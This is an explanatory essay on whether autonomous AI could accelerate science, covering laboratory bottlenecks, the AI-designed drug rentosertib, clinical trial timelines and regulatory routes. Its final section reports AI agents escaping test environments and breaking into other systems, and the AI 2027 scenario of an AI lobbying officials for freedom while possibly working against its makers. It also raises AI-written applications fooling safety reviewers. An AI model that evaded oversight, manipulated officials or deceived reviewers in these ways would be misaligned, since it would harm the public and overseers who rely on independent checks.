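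The member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the first beams went round the accelerator in September 2008. It cost about 4.6 billion Swiss francs, even though it reused an existing 27-kilometre tunnel. Nine days after the first beams, an electrical fault damaged some of the magnets, and the repairs took more than a year. Better planning might have saved some of the 14 years between approval and the first beams, but the builders still needed factories to make the magnets, and they had to run the machine to find out where it would fail.

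### What is hard to copy

More robots would ease some shortages more than others. Time on large instruments is one of the hardest things to increase. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that AI scientists testing theories in particle physics or astrophysics would have to compete for a few facilities, and each experiment would be expensive.

Scientists may also have to compete for time in automated laboratories. AMP2 will open to the wider research community in 2027, and Tri-Cities Business News reports that scientists will have to compete for access by submitting proposals. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says that many scientists already struggle to get time at experimental facilities, and predicts that such shortages will get worse as AI produces more ideas to test.

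Rare samples are a different problem. The robots in *Self-Building Labs* learned delicate movements by trying them repeatedly, and a failed attempt could damage the only piece of a meteorite. They could practise on a replica, but then the AI would have to verify that the replica behaved like the original.

Supplies can also run short. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives the example of rare earth elements, which come from a few places and are vulnerable to political disputes. The missing enzymes at Ginkgo are a more ordinary case. An AI with its own production facilities might make such enzymes itself, but opening a new mine would take much longer.

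Hands-on know-how looks much easier to copy, although it is hard to acquire. At Ginkgo it included making one stock solution much more alkaline to keep an ingredient dissolved. In the Toronto and Amsterdam project, a person had to help establish how far to lower a needle because the cameras couldn't show it. But once a procedure works, the AI saves it as a program that other robots can adapt, whereas a human technician would have to train each new colleague. A copied procedure may not work on different equipment, so it still needs new checks there.

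### More experiments or shorter projects?

DeBardeleben thinks automated laboratories suit standardised work, which is easiest when samples are small and cheap and a machine can measure the result quickly. Mixtures in a 384-well plate fit this description well, as do many experiments on cells. Powders are harder, and Berkeley needed a separate laboratory for the ones that react with air. Robots are less useful for research on whole animals or with one-off apparatus, where each job is different or most of the time is spent waiting.

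Even where robots work well, they may increase throughput without making each experiment much shorter. In Berkeley's glovebox laboratory, a sample spends about 76 minutes with the dispensing, mixing and grinding equipment and 21 hours in a furnace. Infinitely fast robots would cut the time per sample by only about 6%. Two furnaces with six places each can finish about 14 samples a day. With six furnaces, the laboratory could finish nearly 40 a day before grinding became the bottleneck. Each sample would still take more than 22 hours.

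Faster methods can sometimes shorten the heating time, but shortening it can also spoil the experiment. The original A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours, and slow reactions caused 11 of its 17 failures. People later made two of the compounds the lab had failed to make by regrinding the samples and heating them to higher temperatures.

Robots can shorten a project considerably when people cause the delays between experiments. If a 20-hour incubation ends at three in the morning, a robot can measure the result and start the next round immediately, while a person might not arrive until nine. The Ginkgo experiment took six months, although one incubation in each of its six rounds would have taken only five days in total. Running hundreds of plates, buying ingredients and improving the materials must have taken some of the remaining time. An AI that could do all of this itself, with enough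 robots, might have finished in a few weeks.

A large enough laboratory can also replace some rounds by testing more candidates at once. Ginkgo tested 7,502 mixtures in the first round, before GPT-5 had seen any results. Testing several times as many might have made one of the later rounds unnecessary, but only if good candidates were among them. Andrew Beam, of the AI laboratory company Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, not throughput. If he is right, extra robots would help most when a better idea from one round changed what they tested in the next.

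## Whether prediction can replace slow experiments and trials

Finding out what a new drug does to people usually takes far longer than inventing it. The alternative to a long trial is to predict the drug's effects from early measurements or existing data. AI has become much better at designing drugs, but so far it has done little to shorten trials.

### One drug from start to finish

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule.

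Its software ranked possible targets using molecular data from patients' lungs, maps of how genes and proteins interact, and the text of papers and grant applications. TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target in IPF, was at the top of one list. A second program then designed molecules to block TNIK. The first ones bound well but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too quickly, so the chemists had to improve them. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that getting from the target to a molecule worth developing took about 18 months. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, puts the industry average at 2.5 to 4 years.

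After safety tests in healthy volunteers, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial, a small early test that treated 71 patients at 22 sites in China for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had dosed the first patient in Phase 3, the large trial meant to establish whether the drug works. In *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, Proffitt (2026) reports that the company's schedule has 320 patients taking part for 52 weeks each and approval in September 2030.

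| Stage | Dates | Months | Did AI clearly shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | End of 2019 to mid-2021 | 18 | Yes, by 12 to 30 months |
| Animal studies and first safety trials | Mid-2021 to June 2023 | 24 | No |
| Phase 2a | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 | No |
| Gap before Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 | No |
| Recruiting for Phase 3 | September 2026 to November 2028 | 26 | No |
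| Following the last patient | November 2028 to November 2029 | 12 | No |
| Results, application and review | November 2029 to September 2030 | 10 | No |

The whole project will take nearly eleven years if it goes to plan. If the AI had designed the drug instantly, the project would still take more than nine. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI gets a company to a candidate quickly, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

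Most of the delay isn't biological, however. The two trials in patients need 12 and 52 weeks of treatment, or about 15 of the 129 months. If everything else took no time, the project would go nearly nine times as fast, though some of the animal studies and safety trials also involve fixed time. On this evidence, the case that autonomous AI could greatly speed up medicine is stronger than the design stage alone suggests.

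Recruitment is the longest stage. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each would enrol roughly one patient every four months. Ten times as many sites could in principle finish recruiting in under three months, if they could find enough eligible, willing patients. An AI that searched medical records and handled the paperwork might help a good deal with finding them. It could also shorten the 25-month gap between the trials by preparing Phase 3 while Phase 2a was still running. The company would lose the money spent on preparation if Phase 2a failed, but no patient would be at greater risk.

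The industry as a whole has been getting slower. IQVIA, a company that supplies data to drug makers, reports in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) that the median drug took ten years from its first human trial to approval in 2025. Recruitment took a median of more than 16 months (IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026)), and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials had grown by three months. Rentosertib would take about eight years from first human trial to approval, somewhat less than the median.

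### What the year of follow-up is for

The early results for rentosertib were good. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports changes in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose had gained an average of 98 ml, while patients on placebo had lost 20 ml. But the groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the 95% confidence intervals (11 to 186 ml and −116 to 76 ml) overlap. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

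Other IPF drugs have looked as promising at this point. Three reviews, *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*, *Multi-omics insights into the mechanisms and prognosis of IPF* and *Beyond attenuation*, describe what happened to four of them:

| Drug | Encouraging result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ziritaxestat | Gain of 25 ml at 12 weeks, against a loss of 70 ml on placebo | Two Phase 3 trials found no benefit and more deaths among treated patients |
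| Pamrevlumab | About 70% less decline at 48 weeks | Phase 3 failed |
| Zinpentraxin alfa | Apparent benefit in Phase 2 | Phase 3 failed, and the earlier benefit turned out to come from a few placebo patients who had declined very steeply |
| BMS-986020 | Slower decline over 26 weeks | The company stopped the trial because of harm to the liver and gallbladder |

Ziritaxestat's early result was much like rentosertib's. Approving ziritaxestat after 12 weeks would have given patients a useless and possibly dangerous drug.

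Knowing the biology was not enough to predict the outcomes either. Ziritaxestat blocks an enzyme that makes a signalling molecule called LPA, while BMS-986020 and a newer drug, admilparant, block the same LPA receptor. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in a year-long Phase 3 trial of about 1,255 patients, 60 mg of admilparant twice a day slowed the loss of lung capacity, while the effect of 120 mg was not statistically significant. So three drugs that interfere with the same signal had three different outcomes. Future AI may be able to predict such differences, but it would have to distinguish between drugs that block the same receptor, and between doses of the same drug.

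Finding rare side effects takes many patients as well as time. By the 3/*n* rule that applied to self-driving cars, if all 320 patients took rentosertib and none had a certain reaction, we could conclude only that the reaction affects fewer than about 1% of people. Some of the patients will get a placebo, so the actual upper limit will be higher. Recruiting thousands more would help find rare reactions that appear quickly, but a reaction that takes two years to develop will not show up in a one-year trial of any size.

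### Five times as many drugs, none of them sooner

Most drugs fail in trials, so choosing better ones would be valuable. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the rates for 2014 to 2023. Of the drugs that enter each stage, 47% get through Phase 1, 28% through Phase 2, 55% through Phase 3 and 92% through the final review. Multiplied together, these rates give a drug entering Phase 1 a 6.7% chance of approval. Chancellor (2024) traces the more familiar figure of 10% to an article published in 2014.

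AI seems to have improved success rates in Phase 1 trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* summarises a study by Jayatunga and colleagues in which 21 of 24 drugs discovered with AI succeeded in Phase 1, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in Phase 2. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found a similar pattern at small companies. Their AI-enabled programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, well above comparable programmes, but did no better in Phase 2.

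*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, whereas Phase 2 tests whether hitting the target helps against the disease. AI may be good at designing molecules but not yet at understanding the biology. The Phase 1 advantage might also be partly due to the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

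If AI raised Phase 1 success to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.7% to about 12%. To reach 50%, each of the three phases would need a success rate of around 82%. Phase 2 success is far below that, though the drugs in these studies come from AI that is now several years old.

Suppose that a much better AI does get there. If 100 drugs enter trials each year and each successful one takes ten years, the result is:

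| | 10% succeed | 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering trials in 2027 | 100 | 100 |
| Drugs eventually approved | 10 | 50 |
| Year of approval | 2037 | 2037 |

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo argues that a higher chance of success doesn't make a trial faster, because the organisers have to recruit and follow patients however good the drug is. Patients could get five times as many drugs without getting any of them sooner. Teslo was replying to Amodei, who had suggested to Patel that trials of better drugs might take a year.

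A higher success rate can shorten the wait for an effective drug even if no single trial gets faster. If researchers test drugs for a disease one at a time, at a 10% success rate they will have an average of nine failures before the first success. If each failure takes four years and the success takes ten, patients wait an average of 46 years for a drug that works. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure on average, and the wait is 14 years. The advantage is much smaller if ten companies test ten drugs at once, since even at the 10% rate there is about a 65% chance that at least one will succeed.

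A drug that works very well also needs a smaller trial, because the number of patients required to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. At Insilico's expected pace, recruiting 320 patients would take 26 months, while recruiting 80 would take six or seven. Organisers can also stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, as Teslo acknowledges. Amodei's one-year trial is therefore possible for a very effective drug against a disease that responds quickly. But a trial of 80 people could miss a serious reaction that affects one patient in fifty.

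The fivefold increase in drugs isn't guaranteed either. Osteoporosis researchers have an unusually predictive animal test, in which they remove a rat's ovaries to reproduce the bone loss that follows menopause. According to Teslo, 84% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet companies have only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development, because the trials are usually too expensive to be worth running, even with good odds of success. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

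### Shortening the tests themselves

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that stands in for the slow outcome a trial is meant to test. In osteoporosis, the obvious surrogate is bone density, which a scan can measure long before enough people have broken bones. Surrogates have had a large effect in cancer research. Teslo cites a 2015 study of blood cancers, for which US regulators relied on surrogates in about 92% of approvals. These cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, for which regulators relied on surrogates in only about half of approvals.

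AI could find new surrogates by searching old trials for early changes that predicted later ones. But it would need the results of those trials. Researchers spent 12 years getting regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate, which Teslo blames largely on data scattered between companies, poor funding and a slow approval process. A bad surrogate can also do great harm, because doctors may give a drug approved because of it to millions of people before anyone notices. In trials in the 1980s, sodium fluoride made women's spines denser but no less likely to break.

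Running tests in parallel is safer because it doesn't require trusting a prediction. The admilparant trial compared two doses with one placebo group. If Bristol Myers Squibb had tested only the higher dose, it might have needed another year-long trial to find out that the lower one worked. An adaptive trial also changes course as results come in, under rules its designers set in advance. Zinpentraxin alfa's Phase 3 trial ended early under such a rule. Stopping early frees patients and money for other drugs, but it doesn't shorten the follow-up for a drug that works. Checking often and acting on small numbers also raises the risk of dropping a good drug because of chance results.

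Simulating patients would save more time if it worked. A modest version would simulate only the placebo group, so that everyone in the trial could take the drug and recruitment would go faster. Two trials of drugs for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis show why this is risky. Over 12 weeks, patients on placebo lost an average of 70 ml of lung capacity in ziritaxestat's early trial but only 20 ml in rentosertib's. A simulation based on the first group would have raised rentosertib's apparent benefit from about 119 ml to 168 ml. Both groups were small, and a model trained on thousands of patients should do better, but it would still need to account for differences between hospitals and between the people who volunteer.

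A more ambitious use of prediction is to simulate the drug's effect as well. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) describes how analysis can already replace some trials of biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological medicines. Laboratory tests can sometimes compare a copy with the original so closely that a further trial of whether it works would add little. But the essay argues that no prediction can replace a trial of a new Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has tested in people. People know much less about the effects of such a drug than about those of a biosimilar. Insilico's drug is closer to the Alzheimer's case, and the company is running a conventional trial even though it also has software for predicting trial outcomes (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

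Skipping animal studies could save months, or longer for experiments that, as Blekhman points out, have to wait for mice to grow old. Little might be lost where animal results are a poor guide to human ones. Zinpentraxin alfa, for example, reduced scarring in preclinical tests but later failed in a clinical trial. Human cells may be a better choice for some questions. Google DeepMind reports that its Co-Scientist system chose three existing drugs to try against liver scarring, and two of them blocked it in live human liver cells. Neither of the two drugs that a Stanford expert chose showed any benefit. But a test on liver cells can't detect harm to the heart or brain, so a drug could pass it and still poison the first volunteers, which is the main thing animal safety tests are meant to prevent.

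### How much the existing data could reveal

All these methods use data that scientists have collected or soon will. A sufficiently intelligent AI might learn far more from such data than people do, and so need far fewer experiments. The classic statement of this idea is *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the story, humanity receives a few images from another universe, at intervals long enough for people to work out much of that universe's physics by thinking about each one. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

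The argument that prediction can replace slow experiments rests on how much information data can contain. A yes-or-no observation can at best eliminate half of the possibilities, so thirty well-chosen observations could identify one hypothesis out of a billion. Human scientists are far less efficient, because they have read only a small part of the literature and usually consider a few hypotheses at a time. Existing data could therefore be enough to make many new discoveries.

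There is some evidence that combining known facts can lead to discoveries. Patel's example is a researcher who noticed that magnesium deficiency and migraine have similar effects on the brain, which led to magnesium as a migraine treatment. Both effects were already known, but nobody had connected them. Patel asked Alexander and Kokotajlo why language models, trained on nearly everything written, hadn't made discoveries of this kind. Alexander replied that the number of possible combinations is enormous and that people rarely spot such links either. Kokotajlo thought developers had not trained the models to find them.

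A team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before the team had published its answer, the AI system Co-Scientist was given the same problem. According to Google DeepMind, it proposed five explanations in two days and ranked the team's own first. Having that explanation earlier could have saved years of searching, but the scientists knew it was right only because they had already spent those years testing it.

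The limit on this approach follows from the rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

odds after the data = odds before × (chance of the data if A is true / chance of the data if B is true)

If two hypotheses make the same data equally likely, the data don't change the odds between them, however intelligent the reasoner is. Newton's theory and general relativity differ by about one part in a billion on how an apple falls, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claims only that the AI would be considering general relativity. The AI could think of the theory and might prefer it for its elegance, but the video would not confirm it.

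The same is true of rentosertib. Suppose the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 500. There would still be a 90% chance of seeing no cases among the 54 people who took it in the Phase 2a trial, so their results could hardly distinguish it from a drug that never causes liver failure. If the liver failure appeared only after a year of treatment, a 12-week trial couldn't distinguish the two at all.

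A good reply is that the AI would have other evidence, since it could study similar molecules, liver cells and people with unusual genes. *AI Meets IPF*, for instance, cites research linking a mutation that disables TNIK to intellectual disability. People got this clue to what the enzyme does without a trial. But lacking the enzyme from birth is different from blocking it for a year at the age of 70. Evidence of this sort can make a hypothesis much more or less likely, and a superintelligence would surely use it better than people do. How often such evidence would be strong enough to replace a trial is unknown and probably varies a lot between drugs.

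### Hurricanes and ageing

Weather forecasting shows how well prediction can work when the data exist. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on a reconstruction of decades of global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Satellites, ships and weather stations had already recorded those storms, so the developers didn't have to wait for new ones. Each storm also lasts only days or weeks, so forecasters soon find out whether a prediction was right.

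Human ageing, by contrast, takes decades, and nobody has tracked the same large group of people's cells and organs in detail from youth to death. Stored samples can fill some of the gaps. UK Biobank, for example, holds samples from about half a million volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, and an AI could search their blood for signs that predicted who would die early.

Even a perfect archive of this kind would contain no data on the effects of treatments that nobody in it had received. Similarly, the hurricane model can forecast a storm's path, but it couldn't predict whether a new method of weakening storms would work, because its records include no storm on which anyone had tried it.

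Insilico's work on ageing has this problem. It uses "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA or levels of proteins, and TNIK stands out in several of them. However, something can predict age well without causing ageing. Grey hair is a fairly good sign of age, but dyeing it doesn't make anyone live longer. Zhavoronkov told reporters that TNIK looks like a longevity target, but that the company would need multiple experiments to prove it.

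An aging clock would become a useful surrogate endpoint if researchers could show that treatments which slow it also extend life. To show this, they need measurements from before and after treatments that have already extended people's lives. Trials in mice take only a few years, but Teslo warns that most animal results don't carry over to people. A trial that measured human lifespan directly would have to follow large numbers of people for decades. A superintelligence that arrived in 2028 could make excellent use of every sample stored by then, but it would have to start collecting any missing measurements and wait for the results.

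## Whether autonomous AI could get past regulators and other institutions

Rentosertib's schedule runs for nearly eleven years, and the last ten months are for analysing the results, applying for approval and waiting for a decision. A regulator that decided instantly would save less than 8% of the total. But institutions also cause delays much earlier, because somebody has to approve each trial, each hospital's part in it and the money to pay for it. Unlike a year of follow-up, these delays would end if the people responsible decided to end them. The claim that AI would remove institutional limits therefore depends on a reason to expect those people to do so, or on a way for an AI to manage without them.

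An AI could get past regulators and other institutions in five ways. It could speed up paperwork and review, persuade people to change the rules, work inside organisations that need no outside approval, move to more permissive places, or benefit from governments' fear of falling behind their rivals.

### Faster paperwork and review

Hebenstreit and colleagues report that preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, take an average of 199 days to appear in a journal. In the studies they cite, the time from submission to publication ranged from 91 to 639 days. They think AI could replace slow rounds of review with continuous checking, while people set standards and handle difficult cases.

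The 199-day delay mainly affects people who wait for a journal's approval before acting on a result, as many doctors do. Other scientists can use a preprint from the day it appears. Ethics approval, which takes an average of 50 to 138 days, is a bigger obstacle because a study can't start without it. Cutting 138 days to a week would save over four months, which is longer than the follow-up in the three-month drug study described at the start.

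The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recently tested faster drug reviews. Its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, announced in June 2025, set a target of one to two months for reviewing certain drugs, compared with the usual 10 to 12 months. Companies with a voucher submit parts of their application early. A team of FDA doctors and scientists reviews the parts simultaneously, questions the company during the review, and then holds a one-day meeting. The legal standards for approval stay the same.

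By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. Some of the advertised times understated how long approval took. The FDA (2026) said it decided on the lung cancer drug Hernexeos 44 days after filing, but it counted from when it accepted the application, not when the company submitted it. The full time was 104 days, according to an AgencyIQ analysis cited in RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists. A second approval, which the FDA commissioner said had taken 55 days, took 90.

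Three months is still quick, and the FDA managed it mainly by reorganising people's work. This supports the fast view, because it suggests that much of the usual wait isn't needed for a careful decision. AI that checked data and drafted questions could presumably shorten the wait further.

However, CSPI (2026), a consumer group, pointed out that 10 of the 22 drugs came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. A congressman complained that political leaders were making the decisions (BioSpace, *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*, 2026). Peter Stein, former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS, *DIA*). Marty Makary, the commissioner who had launched the programme, left in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. In November, Reuters reported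 that the FDA had shelved the programme, though the health department denies this. One of Reuters' sources said that companies could still submit applications but that these were not advancing.

If that is right, a perfect application would not have helped. The speed depended on an official with the authority to demand it, and it didn't last long after he was gone.

### What Operation Warp Speed overlapped

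Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, is the best example of institutions hurrying. New vaccines had usually taken many years, but Moderna's took eleven months. Moderna settled on a design by 13 January, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved only a few days, though it might have shortened the years of earlier research that made that speed possible.

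| Step | What changed | Time for Moderna's vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Early trials | Phase 3 began before the earlier phases had finished | About four months from the first volunteer to Phase 3 |
| Manufacturing | Production began before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked | Ran alongside the trials |
| FDA review | The agency put it ahead of other work | 18 days |
| Gap between the two doses | Nothing | 28 days |
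| Waiting for infections | 30,000 people took part, so enough cases appeared quickly | About four months from the start of Phase 3 to the application |
| Safety follow-up | Nothing, once the FDA had set the requirement | A median of at least two months after the second dose |

The programme saved time mostly by running steps in parallel. The two doses and the safety follow-up together took about three months, and no amount of money could have shortened that without changing the evidence. White House officials resisted the requirement for two months of follow-up, but the FDA kept it.

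The other eight months were more flexible, and an autonomous AI with its own factories might have shortened them a good deal, especially by organising the trials. Warp Speed cost more than $10 billion, partly because the government paid for doses of vaccines that might have failed. Few companies would take that risk for an ordinary drug, but many might if AI made factories cheap.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for infections to occur. Moderna had to follow 30,000 people to record 196 cases of COVID-19. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 after a challenge trial with fewer than 200 participants. Doctors can treat cholera very effectively, so the volunteers ran little risk.

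British researchers received ethics approval for the first COVID-19 challenge trial in February 2021, two months after Britain had begun vaccinating the public, so it came too late to help the first vaccines. None of the 36 young volunteers became seriously ill. An AI that had argued for an earlier trial would have been right that these volunteers would be safe, but nobody could have been sure of that in early 2020, when there was no reliable treatment. An earlier trial could have removed the wait for participants to catch the virus, but a large safety trial would still have been necessary. A trial of 36 young people can't show how well a vaccine protects old people, or detect a side effect that affects one person in 10,000.

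### Which delays protect people

Some slow rules protect people and others only cause delay, but proposals to cut red tape often treat them the same. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the people at risk gain from the delay. If an ethics committee meets once a month and an application arrives the day after a meeting, the trial's participants gain nothing from the four-week wait. Two months of safety follow-up in a vaccine trial is useful because it can reveal harm before millions of people take the vaccine. Longer trials can also show whether a treatment works. The drug ziritaxestat looked good after 12 weeks, but the longer trials that regulators required showed that it didn't work.

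Many rules both protect people and cause delays. An application may wait three months for an ethics committee that needs only a few hours to consider it. AI could remove the wait and keep the committee's independent judgement. But if the applicant's own AI made the decision, the approval would be faster but would no longer protect anyone.

Some delays also give people time to object. Residents near a proposed chemical plant have to find out about it, work out how it would affect them and perhaps hire an expert. Their own AI could help them cut this from months to days, but not to seconds unless they let it decide for them.

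An AI that writes applications well could make slow checks more valuable. If it can make a weak safety case look as good as a strong one, reviewers will need to rely less on the argument and more on independent measurements. An automated reviewer might do this better than people, but someone would first have to show that the applicant's AI couldn't fool it.

### Advice and persuasion

The AI Futures Project claims that superintelligence could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape, which would mean changing the rules rather than filling in forms faster. The group argues that AI is already close to the people who make the rules, citing a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also notes that the US tariffs of April 2025 matched what four popular AI models suggested when people asked how to calculate a tariff policy, although the government denied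 using them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes how officials could go from consulting an AI to obeying it. A superintelligence called Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior US officials within a few months. It gives excellent advice, trades favours between politicians and lobbies for more freedom to act. The forecasters don't assume that it could talk anyone into anything, and write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

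That makes the scenario more believable but weakens the claim that AI would remove institutional limits on science. Drug companies already employ plenty of good lobbyists, and the median drug still takes ten years from its first human trial to approval. In the scenario, too, new medicines are still moving slowly through the FDA in mid-2028, even though the authorities almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations by then.

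Opponents of a change could use AI too. Narayanan doubted that an AI could be superhuman at running a company, because its competitors would have the same AI (Cotra and Narayanan). The same argument applies to lobbying. If a drug company uses AI to argue for shorter trials, a patients' group can use AI to find flaws in the proposal. This would not help much in *AI 2027*, where a single company controls the best system. Persuasion is therefore much more likely to work if one organisation has superintelligence than if everyone does.

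Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) imagines AI forecasters that voters and politicians trust because their predictions are good. A regulator advised by such a forecaster might drop a useless requirement without any lobbying. But a forecaster earns this trust only as its predictions come true, so an AI that forecast the results of year-long trials would need at least a year to build a record. Better evidence might also lead a regulator to keep a rule or add a new one.

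Officials answer to voters as well as advisers. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. The poll was about AI in general, and many of the same people would presumably welcome a faster cure for cancer, but it does suggest that a politician who gave AI systems more authority would be taking a political risk.

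### The first adopter and the last

AI may get past institutions without any change to their rules if enough people can use it without asking permission. This is why the AI Futures Project expects the boldest adopters to set the pace. A hospital that buys a tool to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can open a chatbot. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In its forecasts, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces.

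Cotra described the disagreement as one between a universal claim, which is about every case, and an existential claim, which is about at least one. The date by which AI has taken over every job depends on the slowest adopters, in fields such as medicine and law. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear, which takes only one adopter. She was especially worried about harmful uses, because regulation and public reluctance restrain them less.

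Narayanan replied that they should discuss specific dangers. For engineered pandemics, he would rather control the materials needed to make a pathogen than pause AI development. He still expected the wider effects of AI to take decades. When Cotra asked what he would think if AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money, he said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

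One bold laboratory can make a discovery, but most patients depend on cautious doctors to adopt it. The fastest-adopter argument therefore explains well how new knowledge could appear quickly, but is much weaker on how everyone would benefit from it.

The boldest adopters of AI have the most freedom in work that needs no outside approval, such as an AI company running experiments on its own computers or a battery company testing new materials in its own laboratory. Such companies can also avoid waiting for grants. Watney argues in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* that AlphaFold and other major successes came from organisations that could bypass the normal grant system. A standard US biomedical grant provides around $600,000 over three to five years for a project the scientist specifies in advance. AlphaFold needed years of steady funding for a large team, which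 Google DeepMind could provide itself.

Watney wants the US government to fund 25 independent laboratories for seven years, at $10–50 million a year each. Agencies could start without a new law because they already have flexible spending powers. So some institutional obstacles are habits that officials could change now.

Working in-house is probably the strongest of the five routes. An autonomous AI with money and a laboratory could do a great deal of chemistry, materials science and cell biology without asking permission for each experiment. It would still depend on outsiders for patients, restricted pathogens or a site for a large factory. Internal work can also draw scrutiny when it affects outsiders. In 2026, AI agents escaped companies' test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. California sued OpenAI, and Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal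 investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. More autonomous AI can therefore lead to more rules, even for work that used to need no approval.

### Moving to a more permissive place

Companies that dislike one country's rules can often go to another. Drug developers already run many early trials in Australia, where most can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. An AI could compare the rules in every country and prepare dozens of applications at once.

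Moving work to countries that grant permission quickly helps more if the AI can split up the project. Suppose a project needs five permissions, and each is quick to get in 20 out of 100 countries, drawn at random separately for each permission. The chance that at least one country is quick for all five is only about 3%. But if each step can take place in a different country, the AI has 20 quick countries to choose from for each step. Moving therefore works well for a project whose parts can travel, such as data, designs and frozen samples, and less well for one that needs the same patients throughout.

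Running trials in a permissive country also helps less at the approval stage. A trial there can show that a drug works, but other countries' regulators still have to accept the evidence. The FDA, for example, accepts foreign trials only if they meet its standards for good practice and it can check the data. A country that attracted trials by letting companies follow weaker standards might produce results that other countries wouldn't accept.

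In *AI 2027*, the United States and China create special economic zones for new factories and laboratories, where AI plans the work and "red tape is waived". By late 2029 there are zones all over the world. Real proposals are more modest. OpenAI (2024) suggested AI Economic Zones, in which state and federal governments would speed up permits for data centres and power plants. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* recommends putting the zones where fewer parties have to agree, including on federal land where local authorities have little control.

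A government has to create each of these zones. They replace many separate permissions with one large one, which could save years, but the government can refuse that permission or later withdraw it. Some governments are adding restrictions instead. New York has imposed a year-long moratorium on very large new data centres, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*.

Zones would also speed up construction more than medicine. A company that doesn't have to wait for a building permit can finish its laboratory sooner, but patients in a zone will take just as long to respond to a drug as patients elsewhere.

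### Rivalry between states

Governments might give AI more freedom because they fear losing to another country, which is the main reason in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a committee of company and government representatives hears evidence in October 2027 that OpenBrain's best AI may be working against its makers. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. The following year, the same rivalry leads American military leaders to take people out of the decision-making loop and both governments to set up the special economic zones.

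This is plausible, since governments have often relaxed rules in wartime. But rivals can also agree to limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes the United States and China agreeing to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

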